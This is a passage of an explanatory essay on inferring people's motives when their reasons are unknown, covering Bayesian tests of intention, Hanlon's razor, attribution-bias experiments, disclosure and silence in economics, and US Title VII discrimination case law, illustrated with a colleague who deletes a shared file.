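We could learn more about Alice by watching her play a hand in which she has seen Bob's cards. If she knows that his hand is weaker, she probably wants the money if she calls, and probably wants him to have it if she folds. Because we know what she believes, we can infer what she wants from her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this inference already relies on many assumptions, such as that she tries to get what she wants, though most people would grant that one.

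More generally, an observer can look for a change that would matter to someone with one motive but not to someone with another. A particularly useful change is to guarantee that the supposed goal will be achieved anyway. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to define intention in language models. Roughly, a model intended an outcome if it meaningfully changes its response once that outcome is guaranteed. In the paper's example, a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If he says that an ambulance is already coming and it recommends aspirin instead, then it intended him to call the ambulance.

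Suppose that a week after the deletion, before anyone has complained, the colleague finds a similar file, but knows that software has already removed the customers' addresses. If she deleted the first file to protect customers, she now has no reason to prefer any of her three options, so the chance that she deletes this one is only one in three. If she acted by mistake or out of malice, the probability of each option is the same as before. If she leaves the file alone, the probability of hidden information rises from 36% to 72%, and malice falls to 1%. If she deletes it, hidden information falls to 21%, a mistake rises to 70% and malice rises to 9%.

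To distinguish malice from a mistake, the team needs a different change, such as telling her that they use these files every week. A colleague who thought the files were no longer used would then stop deleting them, but a malicious one would have no reason to stop, though the news might make her suspect that someone was watching.

The test can also distinguish what a person aims at from what she merely foresees. The protective colleague may have known that the team would lose its figures. But if the figures had already become unreadable and the addresses had not, she would still have deleted the file, whereas someone who wanted the team to lose the figures would have had no reason to delete it.

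Ward and colleagues note that an agent that responds at random will sometimes change its response after the outcome is guaranteed, and we wouldn't say it intended anything. They therefore look for consistent changes over many cases. With an employer or a government, we may have only one case, and a single change is weaker evidence of intention.

The test can also miss a real motive when the agent has two. The woman in the earlier example vacuums early because she will have no time later and because the noise annoys her neighbour. If builders are already annoying him, she may vacuum anyway because she is still short of time. By this definition she didn't intend to annoy him, though on an ordinary morning that may be why she does it.

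### Hanlon's razor

When the evidence doesn't favour one motive over the others, many people fall back on Hanlon's razor, the advice never to blame malice for something that stupidity explains well enough. In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) take malice to include moral defects such as prejudice and excessive self-interest, and stupidity to include having been misled or a moment's inattention. They limit the advice to cases in which both explanations are plausible.

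In Bayesian terms, the razor is the claim that mistakes are so much more common than malice that we should assume a mistake whenever one would explain the act. The example above already followed this advice by making the prior for a mistake 13 times the prior for malice. But a prior can't justify the word "never". Leaving hidden information aside, suppose the team discovers something eight times as probable if the colleague was malicious as if she made a mistake. The odds are still 13 to 8 in favour of a mistake. A second, independent discovery of the same strength makes the odds 64 to 13 in favour of malice, a probability of 83%, even if a mistake could still explain each discovery on its own.

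Ballantyne and Ditto reject the general claim that stupidity is more common than malice in conflicts. They give Pol Pot as an example of someone whose wrongs came from malice, and Richard Nixon as someone who combined both faults. Nixon's directive to his aides to break into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated the whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg was plausibly both bad and stupid. A claim about what is usually true allows for rare exceptions like Pol Pot, but his case does show that the prior has to fit the kind of case. Mistakes may explain nearly every missing file in an office with confusing folders, but very few of the missing wallets on a train known for pickpockets. Nixon's case doesn't fit any list that treats malice and mistake as mutually exclusive, as the list for the colleague did.

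Their more damaging objection is that the person we disagree with may be right, which would leave no error for stupidity or malice to explain. When we use the razor to choose between two unflattering accounts of someone else, we assume that we have judged the act correctly. In the example, we would be ignoring the 36% chance that the colleague knew something the team didn't. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest that we seriously examine our own competence and motives before we attribute stupidity or malice to anyone.

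The razor might still be useful as a correction, since there is psychological evidence that people are too quick to see bad motives in their opponents. But nobody knows how much it corrects this bias, or whether it does so at all when people are angry. It can also overcorrect, because someone who expects others to apply it can escape suspicion by pretending to be confused.

Ballantyne and Ditto retell a story that Joe Biden told at Yale in 2015. As a young senator, Biden was disgusted that Jesse Helms had argued against a bill to help disabled people, and he complained that Helms didn't care about them. A senior colleague, Mike Mansfield, replied that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy after reading about him in a newspaper. Biden concluded that he should question other people's judgement but never their motives. The story doesn't support a rule that broad. Biden changed his mind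 because he learned that Helms had done something demanding, which was good evidence about his motives but didn't settle whether he was right about the bill.

Ballantyne and Ditto think how readily we suspect malice should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. If we miss real malice, someone may exploit us, and if we see malice that isn't there, we lose people we could have worked with. This is sensible advice about how to act, but the harm an error would do doesn't make malice any more or less probable. The team can think there is only a 6% chance the colleague is malicious and still back up the shared drive. A careless colleague might delete another file too, so the backup is worth having either way, and the team can make it without accusing her of anything.

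## How people judge those whose reasons they do not know

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how people infer what someone is like from what she did. Their best-known finding is that we attribute too much of a person's behavior to her character and too little to her circumstances. Some of the evidence for this also fits a more charitable reading.

### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by a student at another university. The answer either defended or criticised Castro. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen his side, and others that he had been assigned it. All the readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). A second experiment, with 97 students, used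 the opening speech of a college debate instead of an exam answer.

| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Exam answer | Debate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to defend Castro | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Chose to criticise Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |
| Had to defend Castro | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| Had to criticise Castro | 22.9 | 23.7 |

Readers judged the attitudes of the two groups of exam writers to be 21 points apart, although neither group had chosen its side. If the instruction to take one side fully explained the essays, as it seems to, readers should have made the same guess about both groups, probably near the average student's view (the readers' own attitudes averaged about 32 in both experiments). Readers did make some allowance for the instruction, since the gap was 42 points when the writers had a free choice.

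The readers had noticed the instruction. Those who saw a compulsory defence of Castro in the debate experiment rated the speaker's freedom at about 2, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some students write a speech to order before judging anyone else's, to remind them what writing one was like, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates.

A fluent defence of Castro may have shown that the speaker had thought of such arguments before. To make this less likely, Jones and Harris ran a third experiment, in which 125 men heard a recorded speech about racial segregation. On the tape, the experimenter gave the speaker a list of ready-made arguments for both sides. Listeners still credited speakers with the views they had expressed, whether or not the speakers had chosen their side. They even inferred the speakers' views on subjects the speech hadn't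 mentioned, such as whether unions should be free to organise workers.

Some readers in the debate experiment saw the same speech, which gave arguments for both sides. They rated the speaker's attitude toward Castro at about 40 if he had been told to criticise Castro, and at 33 if he had been told to defend him. This was sensible, because a debater who doesn't fully argue the side he was given probably dislikes it. An observer who knows what pressure someone was under can learn about her from how far she gave in to it.

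The estimates varied most when a writer had to defend Castro, which few American students would have done unprompted. Among seven readers who judged such a speech without writing one first, their own attitudes correlated 0.93 with the ones they attributed to the speaker. Jones and Harris suggest that people rely on their own views when the act and the circumstances suggest different conclusions. Seven readers are far too few to establish this, and the correlation disappeared among eight others who had first written an assigned speech. But it plausibly explains how two members of the colleague's team could disagree about her. A person's own attitude is some evidence of what other people think, though it is a sample of one.

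### Is this a bias?

Jones and Harris concluded that people allow for constraints, but "perhaps do not weight these factors as heavily" as a rational analysis would require. Later psychologists, who were less tentative, named this tendency the correspondence bias. Many explained it by the fundamental attribution error, a supposed habit of underestimating how much situations influence behaviour. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, cite 13 papers that replicated the basic result. The tendency is real, but whether it is a mistake depends on what a rational reader would have concluded.

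*The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2015) compares the standard argument for calling the attribution error a mistake to reasoning about a phone that won't charge. Either the phone or the socket might be faulty, and once you find out that the socket is dead, you have no reason to suspect the phone. But a dead socket stops every phone from charging, while students told to write an essay don't all comply. When Steven Sherman asked students in 1980 to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% did.

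Suppose that 30 of 100 students support Castro and 70 oppose him. Their teacher tells them all to defend him in an essay. All 30 supporters do, as do 50 of the opponents, while the other 20 opponents refuse or write something else. Of the 80 students who defend Castro, 30 support him. A reader who sees one of these 80 essays should therefore become slightly more confident that its writer supports Castro, moving from 30% to about 38%, because the writer can't be one of the 20 opponents who didn't defend him.

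Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, gives the two conditions under which a compulsory essay would be no evidence of the student's attitude. The teacher must have ignored the students' attitudes when assigning sides, and the instruction must have been equally compelling to students of every opinion. An instruction that nobody could resist would meet the second condition, and so would one that supporters and opponents disobeyed equally often.

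Walker and colleagues' model adds the strength of a person's disposition to the strength of the situational pressure and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)). A museum visitor with a disposition of 1 towards donating would donate 73% of the time if nobody was watching, and 92% of the time if an attendant by the donation jar added 1.5. An observer who thinks the average visitor's disposition is zero should revise his estimate of a particular visitor's disposition to 0.39 if he sees her donate unwatched, 0.75 if she donates despite strong pressure not to, and only 0.08 if she donates under strong pressure to do so. The model reproduces the pattern in the Castro experiments, with a large gap between free essays and a smaller one between compulsory essays.

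The model reproduces the pattern more easily than the size of the gap. Walker and colleagues chose its values because they seemed plausible, and nobody had asked the original readers what they expected. In the 2022 version, 88% of students with neutral attitudes would comply with the instruction, but only about 74% of all students would, because the model also assumes that attitudes vary widely. On these assumptions, the two kinds of compulsory essay should produce estimates about 25 points apart, more than the gaps of 21 and 18 points that Jones and Harris found.

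Michael Morris and Richard Larrick provided a better figure for compliance when they repeated the Castro experiment in 1995 and asked participants how likely they thought various people were to write the essay. On average, participants expected 85% to comply. If we increase the pressure in the 2022 model until 85% of students comply, the gap should be about 16 points. By this standard, the 1967 readers were slightly too ready to infer attitudes. The result is sensitive to how widely attitudes actually varied, which nobody measured either. Morris and Larrick avoided this problem by comparing each participant's conclusion with the probabilities that participant had stated, and found the two consistent.

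The results of a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone are also hard to explain if people simply neglect situations. Readers saw an essay for or against legalising marijuana and learned that its author already held the opinion it expressed. When Quattrone asked whether something about the experiment might have pushed the author towards that side, they thought it had, even though his opinion was enough to explain the essay. Walker and colleagues point out that the same calculation justifies this inference, since neither an opinion nor an instruction guarantees the essay.

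Jennings points out that readers' conclusions about a writer can be consistent with their other beliefs without being true. He cites experiments in which participants actually wrote essays to order and then reported their own attitudes. Readers' estimates of those attitudes were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed. Jennings's model closely matched the estimates of 127 students, though partly because he tried several values for the strength of the instruction and kept the one that fitted best. If he is right, the readers reasoned soundly from some false assumptions about essays and instructions.

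So it is fair to call the readers' judgements biased in the sense of inaccurate, but doubtful that their reasoning was biased. To correct such judgements, it would be better to tell people how many give in to the pressure behind an act. Telling them to disregard any act done under pressure would make them overlook real evidence. Suppose the team discovers that a manager ordered the colleague to delete the file, without giving a reason. If 95% of bad colleagues and 70% of good ones would obey such an order, her obedience should raise the probability that she is bad from 10% to 13%.

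### Judging by the damage and by the speed

The essay readers knew what pressure the writer was under but not what he thought, whereas experimenters studying blame often tell participants what the agent wanted and believed. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) reviews Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments, in which people judged an action's wrongness mainly by how much the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any followed. The outcome had much more effect on their judgements of blame and punishment. In other experiments, people blamed an agent more harshly for the same reckless act when it caused severe rather than minor harm.

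This happens partly because people infer the agent's state of mind from the harm. Kupfer et al. report that Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that observers inferred more carelessness when the harm was worse. That inference is a mistake if two people took exactly the same risk and only one was unlucky, because we learn nothing more about either of them from the outcome.

When nobody knows what precautions an agent took, the outcome may be good evidence of whether they were careful. Suppose that people who check a file before deleting it destroy something important 5% of the time, while those who don't check do so 20% of the time. A colleague deletes a file, and her team thinks it equally likely that she checked and that she didn't. Learning that the file was important should raise the probability that she didn't check from 50% to 80%. This inference would be wrong if the team already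 knew that she had checked. Even when it is right, it supports only a judgment of carelessness, and the size of the loss doesn't show that she meant to cause it.

People also judge an agent by how long she took to decide. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) reports two experiments in which participants thought worse of someone who did the wrong thing quickly than of someone who did it slowly, and particularly well of someone who did the right thing quickly. In one of the scenarios, as Mullen describes it in *Replication of How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, people found a wallet and decided quickly or slowly whether to return it.

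People usually take a quick decision as a sign of certainty. Someone who pockets a wallet at once apparently wasn't tempted to return it, while someone who hesitates was at least drawn to the right choice. This interpretation is reasonable if we already know that the act was wrong, but less so if we don't, because someone with a good reason may also act without hesitating.

Suppose the colleague deleted the file within seconds of opening it. The earlier comparison of her possible motives put the probability of malice at 6%, a mistake at 58% and hidden information at 36%. Suppose also that she would act this fast 80% of the time if she was malicious or had hidden information, but only 40% of the time if she deleted the file by mistake while tidying up, because she would first have to decide which files were old. Her speed then raises the probability of malice to 8% and of hidden information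 to 51%. A team that took her speed as a sign of bad character would miss the larger increase, in the probability that she had hidden information.

### Changing one's mind about a bad person

A first impression does less harm if people give it up when the evidence changes. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants predicted the choices of two people who repeatedly decided whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. The researchers had in fact generated the choices with a computer model. The "bad" agent would inflict a shock for about £0.43, and the "good" one would do so only for about £2.40. After every third choice, participants rated how nasty or nice the agent was and, in most of the experiments, how uncertain they were of their rating.

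In an experiment with 163 participants, people were less certain about the bad agent than the good one, with average uncertainty ratings of 33 and 24. Their predictions also showed that their beliefs about the bad agent changed faster. The same difference appeared in a laboratory group of 38 and in a group of 135 who saw more erratic choices. It did not appear when 111 people judged the skill of good and bad basketball players. But when 189 people judged both the morality and the basketball skill of the same agents, they were less certain about the bad agent's basketball skill too.

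This difference looks like an error by the standard of probability. Siegel and colleagues had matched the two sequences of choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally fast about both agents, but participants did not. The researchers tested whether participants were less certain about the bad agent because his behaviour surprised them more. They asked 30 other people how most people would choose, and the average expectation was not reliably closer to either agent's choices. The group was small, and the test concerned only the average. Being less certain about those who behave badly may be reasonable if people believe that such agents vary more, or change more from one day to the next.

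In one experiment, 364 people each watched one agent begin either well or badly and then become better or worse. When an agent improved, participants revised their opinion more if he had started out bad than if he had started out good. When an agent became worse, his starting point made no such difference. Siegel and colleagues suggest that this flexibility helps people forgive, because a mistaken bad impression won't last.

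However, the same participants changed their ratings by an average of 22 points when an agent became worse and only 11 points when he improved. A common explanation for such an imbalance is that bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly, so a bad act is stronger evidence. That explanation is less convincing in an experiment that matched the evidence. A person can therefore recover from a bad reputation faster than expected and still lose a good one faster than she can earn it back. The choices involved fairly mild wrongdoing, and Siegel and colleagues caution that beliefs about murderers may not change in the same way.

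The agents in this experiment changed their behaviour, whereas a colleague who explains herself gives others a new way to interpret what she already did, and this affects how far their opinion should move. If she behaves well for a month, her deletion still counts against her, though less and less as other evidence accumulates. But if the team confirms that the company's lawyers told her to delete the file, the deletion no longer counts against her, because in the original model both good and bad colleagues delete a file when there is a justifying reason. The probability that she is bad should therefore fall from 65% to 10%, where it was before anyone noticed the file was missing. A fall to only 30% would be too small.

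People might correct a bad opinion of someone more easily if they are uncertain of it, but Siegel and colleagues didn't test what happens when the person explains herself. Their forgiveness also might not last, because an opinion that improves easily when she explains why she deleted one file may worsen just as easily when another file disappears.

Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) studied new information that changes how people see an act they have already judged, as an explanation can. They note that most research on revised moral impressions instead shows people a series of different acts, some good and some bad. When the information reframed the original act, they found a "positivity bias", the opposite of the usual finding that bad news weighs more. The bias arose partly because the new information led people to attribute the act to outside causes, as learning about the lawyers' instruction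 would do for the colleague. Such a bias would help people whose explanations are true, but it could also help people who invent good ones.

### Experiments that leave the reason out

Few studies directly test what people conclude when they look for a reason and find none. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020) comes fairly close. It reports that people flexibly adjust their judgements of acts that seem fair or unfair when they learn the context. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can revise a judgement once they learn the reason for an act. It doesn't tell us whether the earlier judgement was too harsh, because that depends on how likely a good reason was and how easily the observer could have found one.

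A direct test would have to control both how common the act is among good and bad agents and how thorough the search for reasons was. An experimenter could give two groups the same figures for how often good and bad colleagues delete files, and tell both that a search found no reason for one colleague's deletion. One group would learn that such searches find nine out of ten good reasons, and the other that they find only one in ten. The first group should think considerably worse of the colleague than the second. If both groups gave the same answer, they would be ignoring how likely the search was to find a good reason.

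The experimenter should also ask separately whether the deletion was justified. She could tell a third group that the search was thorough but that innocent errors are common. They should be almost sure that the deletion was unjustified and still think that the person who made it is probably a good colleague. If they gave similar answers about the deletion and the person, they would be making the same mistake as the team member who started keeping private copies.

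## When the agent is asked for a reason and gives none, or a false one

So far, the team hasn't asked the colleague why she deleted the file. Suppose someone does, and she says she would rather not discuss it. The team may have failed to find a reason because they looked in the wrong place, but she presumably knows why she did it. If she had a good reason, she could clear herself in a sentence. Concluding that she had none is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against someone because they gave no explanation or withheld evidence.

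### Why silence can come to mean the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1981 when an inference from silence is sound, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. Both considered a seller who knows more about his goods than the buyer does. He can keep quiet about a defect but can't lie about it, because the buyer can check what he tells her or sue him if it is false.

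In the colleague's case, suppose her reason has a strength from 1 (nothing favoured the deletion) to 5 (it was plainly justified), and the team thinks all five equally likely. She knows the strength, has documents that prove it, and wants the team to rate it as highly as possible. If the team learned nothing from her silence, they would estimate the strength at 3, the average. But a colleague with a 5 would then do better by showing her documents, so if she stays silent, the team can rule out a 5 and has to lower its estimate.

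| Strengths that silence could mean | Team's estimate if she is silent | Who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 | A colleague with a 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.5 | A colleague with a 4 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | A colleague with a 3 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.5 | A colleague with a 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The five steps don't have to happen one after another, since everyone can work through them in advance. By this argument, even a colleague with a poor reason, a 2, will give it, because otherwise the team will take her for a 1.

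The argument depends on her being able to prove what she says. If she could claim a 5 without proof, a colleague with a 1 would claim it too, and the team would learn nothing from the claim. The argument also requires that she knows her own reason and loses nothing by speaking, and that the team knows both and follows the reasoning to the end.

Even when all this holds, silence shows only that nothing justified the deletion. A colleague who deleted the file out of spite had no justification, and neither did one who confused two files. The second has an excuse and would have every reason to prove it if she could, but it is much harder to prove that you misread a file name than to produce a letter from a lawyer. The unravelling argument is therefore more useful for judging whether an act was right than whether the agent is good.

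### When there may be nothing to show

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains why people can often hide bad news by keeping quiet. Dye considered managers who may or may not have learned anything about their firm's prospects. Investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

Suppose that, of 100 colleagues who have deleted a file, 50 can prove nothing about their reasons, perhaps because they have thrown out the relevant emails. Their reasons have an average strength of 3. The other 50 have the same average, with ten colleagues at each strength from 1 to 5, but they have documents to prove it. The 30 with a 3, 4 or 5 show their documents, and the 20 with a 1 or 2 keep quiet. The 70 silent colleagues then have an average of 2.57. Silence therefore still benefits a colleague with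 a 2 but would hurt one with a 3, so the unravelling stops there.

Silence now lowers the team's estimate only slightly, from 3 to 2.57. If just ten of the 100 had no documents, only the colleagues with a 1 would hide theirs, and the estimate would fall to 1.71. So before the team concludes much from a refusal, it should ask whether she could have proved a good reason if she had one. The IT department may know whether her emails from that week still exist.

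Speaking may also mean showing documents that embarrass her or take days to find. Suppose this is as bad for her as losing 1.2 points in the team's estimate. A colleague with a 5 still gains by speaking, since she ends with 3.8 instead of 3. So does one with a 4, who ends with 2.8 instead of 2.5. But a colleague with a 3 would end with 1.8 by speaking and 2 by staying silent, so she keeps quiet and the unravelling stops.

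Sometimes an agent's best reasons are confidential. Suppose that every deletion with a reason of strength 5 follows a confidential instruction from the company's lawyers. Colleagues whose reasons have a strength of 3 or 4 explain themselves, while those with a 1, 2 or 5 keep quiet. The team should then estimate the strength of a silent colleague's reason at 2.67, even though one in three of the silent colleagues has the strongest possible reason. The friend who knows about Nate's surprise party is in the same position as the colleagues with a 5.

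A blanket policy of silence can make silence useless as evidence about a particular act. If an employer never discusses dismissals, even those it could easily defend, outsiders learn nothing about any one dismissal from its silence, though they may still wonder why it adopted the policy.

### How people interpret silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game much like the example. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more for higher guesses, and the receiver earned more for more accurate ones.

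Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were too trusting when a number was withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended on those beliefs.

Withholding a low number benefits senders when receivers are trusting. Suppose that senders always withhold a 1, withhold a 2 half the time and report everything else. A blank then stands for 1.33 on average. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains a whole point by leaving it blank. She has no reason to stop until receivers lower their guesses, and they have no reason to do that if they never learn what the blanks concealed. Outside the laboratory, people usually don't learn what a silence concealed either, so they have no reason to become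 less trusting. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers to understand what silence means.

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, seem to have found the opposite. They ran seven experiments on how people judge someone who declines to answer a personal question. In one, which John described to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants chose which of two people they would rather date. The "Revealer" had answered every question, admitting to extremely unsavoury behaviour such as frequently forgetting to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The "Hider" had given equally unsavoury answers to some questions and declined to answer others.

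People judged the Hider more harshly. Discover reports that participants playing an employer also preferred a job applicant who admitted using drugs to one who left the question unanswered. According to John and colleagues, people judged harshly when the person had chosen to withhold the answer, and they did so because they trusted that person less. People who withheld answers did not foresee being judged this way.

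The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different judgements. A receiver in the number game estimates what the sender is hiding, while someone choosing a date also judges the sort of person who would hide it. In the dating experiment, the Hider's missing answers were at worst as bad as the Revealer's. If participants had followed the unravelling argument to the end, they would have assumed the worst about those answers and been indifferent between the two people. If they had been as trusting as the receivers, they would have preferred the Hider. Even the most suspicious guess about the missing answers therefore can't explain a preference for the Revealer, which has to come from the decision to withhold them.

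A team could make both errors about its colleague. Like the receivers, it could overestimate the strength of the reason she is hiding, and still trust her less than it should because she won't talk. John and colleagues showed that people think less of those who withhold answers, but not that withholders are in fact less trustworthy.

Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* contrasts the consequences of withholding information for individuals and for businesses. Customers may not notice that a restaurant hasn't displayed its hygiene score, whereas an unanswered question on a form is hard to miss. Customers' inattention probably explains some silences in markets, but it doesn't explain those in the number game, where receivers could see that the sender had left the number blank. Receivers also had little reason to disapprove morally, since the rules allowed senders to withhold the number.

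Hiders don't foresee how others will react, which also affects how much their silence reveals. Suppose the team's thorough search has put the probability that the colleague is bad at 65%. If 80% of bad colleagues would refuse to explain themselves and only 40% of good ones would, her refusal raises that probability to 79%. But if 60% of good colleagues would refuse, because they value their privacy and don't realize how bad refusing looks, the probability rises only to 71%.

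### When an employer doesn't explain a rejection

Courts have had to turn this kind of inference into rules. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate intentionally because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court hearing such a claim has to decide what the employer's motive was. A manager who rejects an applicant because he dislikes her shoes may have no justification, but he hasn't broken this law.

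Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) the Supreme Court created a procedure for inferring it. Percy Green, a black mechanic whom the company had laid off, took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. When he later applied for a mechanic's job the company had advertised, it rejected him, citing the protest. The Court accepted this as a lawful reason but held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext, for instance by proving that the company had kept white employees who had done things just as serious.

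The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) sets out three steps. First, the employee must produce enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination (a prima facie case). The employer must then state a legitimate reason for what it did. Finally, the employee gets a fair opportunity to show that the stated reason was a pretext. Throughout, the employee has the burden of persuading the court that the employer discriminated.

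An employee can easily make a prima facie case of discrimination without showing what the employer was thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists four elements: the employee has a protected trait, suffered an adverse decision, was qualified, and was treated worse than someone without the trait.

*Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978) explains why the lack of an explanation can support an inference about motive. The Court presumes that apparently discriminatory acts, "if otherwise unexplained", are more likely than not to rest on impermissible factors, because everyday experience shows that people, especially in business, don't usually act without any reason. Once a court has eliminated the legitimate reasons, an illegitimate one is the most likely explanation left.

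Some invented numbers show why the phrase "if otherwise unexplained" matters. Suppose that, of 100 rejected applicants with a protected trait, 60 weren't qualified, 20 applied for jobs that no longer existed, 12 lost out for some other lawful reason, and 8 were victims of discrimination. The prima facie case rules out the first two groups, so discrimination accounts for 8 of the remaining 20, or 40%. Suppose also that, when asked to explain, employers with a lawful reason say nothing 5% of the time, and those who discriminated say nothing 20% of the time. If the employer says nothing, the probability of discrimination rises to 73%. In this example, it is the employer's silence that makes discrimination more likely than not, because the employer knows its own reason and has every incentive to state a lawful one.

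The presumption is weaker where unattractive but lawful reasons are common. A manager who gives a job to his nephew, for example, may not want to say why. An employer's wider record can also be evidence against a discriminatory motive. The company in *Furnco* had rejected black bricklayers who applied at the gate of the site, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that black bricklayers accounted for 13.3% of the days worked on that job, while minorities made up 5.7% of the bricklayers in the relevant labour force. The Court held that such figures could not rule out discrimination against these applicants, but that judges could consider them when deciding the company's motive.

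*Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) held that, at the second step, the employer must state a reason clearly enough for the employee to answer it, but doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason was the real one. If the employer gives no reason and the court believes the employee's evidence, the employee wins. Very few employers fail to give a reason. The rule's main effect is to make the employer, who knows the real reason, commit to a stated one that the employee can then test.

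### What a false reason proves

Once the employer states a reason, the presumption against it disappears, and the employee has to show that the reason wasn't the true one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court considered what happens if she shows only that. Melvin Hicks, a black supervisor at a halfway house for prisoners, was fired, supposedly for repeatedly breaking the rules. The trial judge didn't believe this, since the managers had overlooked similar or worse conduct by others. He found that they had set out to get rid of Hicks, but that Hicks hadn't proved that race was their reason, since they might have had a personal grudge.

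The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a court that disbelieves the employer's reason may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. This is right as a matter of probability. Suppose a court initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a dismissal was racially motivated, a 15% chance that it came from a grudge, and a 45% chance that it had a legitimate reason. Suppose also that employers give a demonstrably false reason 60% of the time in the first two cases and 5% of the time in the third. The lie raises the probability of a racial motive to 68% and of a grudge to 26%. If the court had started with 15% for race and 40% for a grudge, the same lie would raise the probability of a racial motive to only 26%. In both examples the lie makes a legitimate reason very unlikely, but it doesn't change how likely a racial motive is relative to a grudge.

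Justice David Souter objected in his dissent that the decision rewarded employers for lying. An employer that says nothing loses at once, but one that gives a false reason gets a trial and may win even after the employee exposes the lie. He also thought it unfair to make the employee rule out every other explanation a judge might find in the evidence, including ones the employer never offered. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that Title VII doesn't provide a remedy for perjury, which the law punishes in other ways. Scalia has the better argument about what a lie proves. But Souter's point is about incentives, and a rule that punished exposed lies more heavily might lead more employers to give their real reasons.

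Some lower courts took *Hicks* to mean that an employee always needed evidence of discrimination beyond the employer's false reason. The Supreme Court corrected them in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age discrimination case. Roger Reeves was 57 when his employer dismissed him, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records, and he produced evidence that his records were accurate. The Court held that a prima facie case and a disproved explanation can be enough for a jury to find discrimination. Jurors may treat dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. The employer is also best placed to give the actual reason, so if it can't give a believable legitimate reason, it probably didn't have one.

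The Court added that a disproved explanation will not always be enough. The evidence might make clear that the employer lied to conceal another lawful motive, or the employee might cast only slight doubt on the explanation while strong independent evidence showed that nobody had discriminated.

A stated reason can also be false without being a lie. An employer may dismiss a cashier for a theft that it wrongly believes she committed. The theft can't justify the dismissal, because it never happened, but the employer's belief in it was still the motive. American courts in such cases generally ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason. People can also be sincerely wrong about their own motives, and the reasons given in an AI model's output may not be the ones that drove its behaviour.

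Suppose the team's colleague says that the IT department told her to clear out old files, and the IT department says that it didn't. In the earlier list of motives, the probabilities were 6% for malice, 58% for a mistake and 36% for hidden information. If she would invent a story 60% of the time to cover up malice, 15% of the time to cover up an embarrassing mistake, and 20% of the time to protect a confidence, the probability of malice triples to 18%, but a mistake (45%) and hidden information (37%) are still more likely. The team may also hold the invented story against her, whatever her reason for deleting the files.

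### *Ames* and the attack on the framework

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, joined the Ohio agency that runs the state's youth prisons in 2004. In 2019 she interviewed for a management job there, but the agency gave it to a lesbian woman. A few days after the interview, her supervisors demoted her to the secretarial post she had started in, with a large pay cut, and then hired a gay man to do her old job. She sued, and the lower courts ruled against her at the first step because, in their part of the country, an employee from a majority group also had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that hers was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. Either statistics or evidence that a gay person had made the decisions would have been enough.

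In Bayesian terms, this rule assigned a lower prior probability to discrimination against majority groups and so required more evidence of it. Ohio defended the rule along these lines, as just another way of asking whether the decision, if unexplained, suggested discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in June 2025. Title VII protects "any individual", so courts can't demand more evidence from some employees because of their group.

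The law requires courts to hold everyone to the same standard at the first step. The Court didn't find that both kinds of discrimination are equally common, and its decision would stand even if they weren't. Judges can't require evidence of the circumstances, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they may still consider it when an employee offers it.

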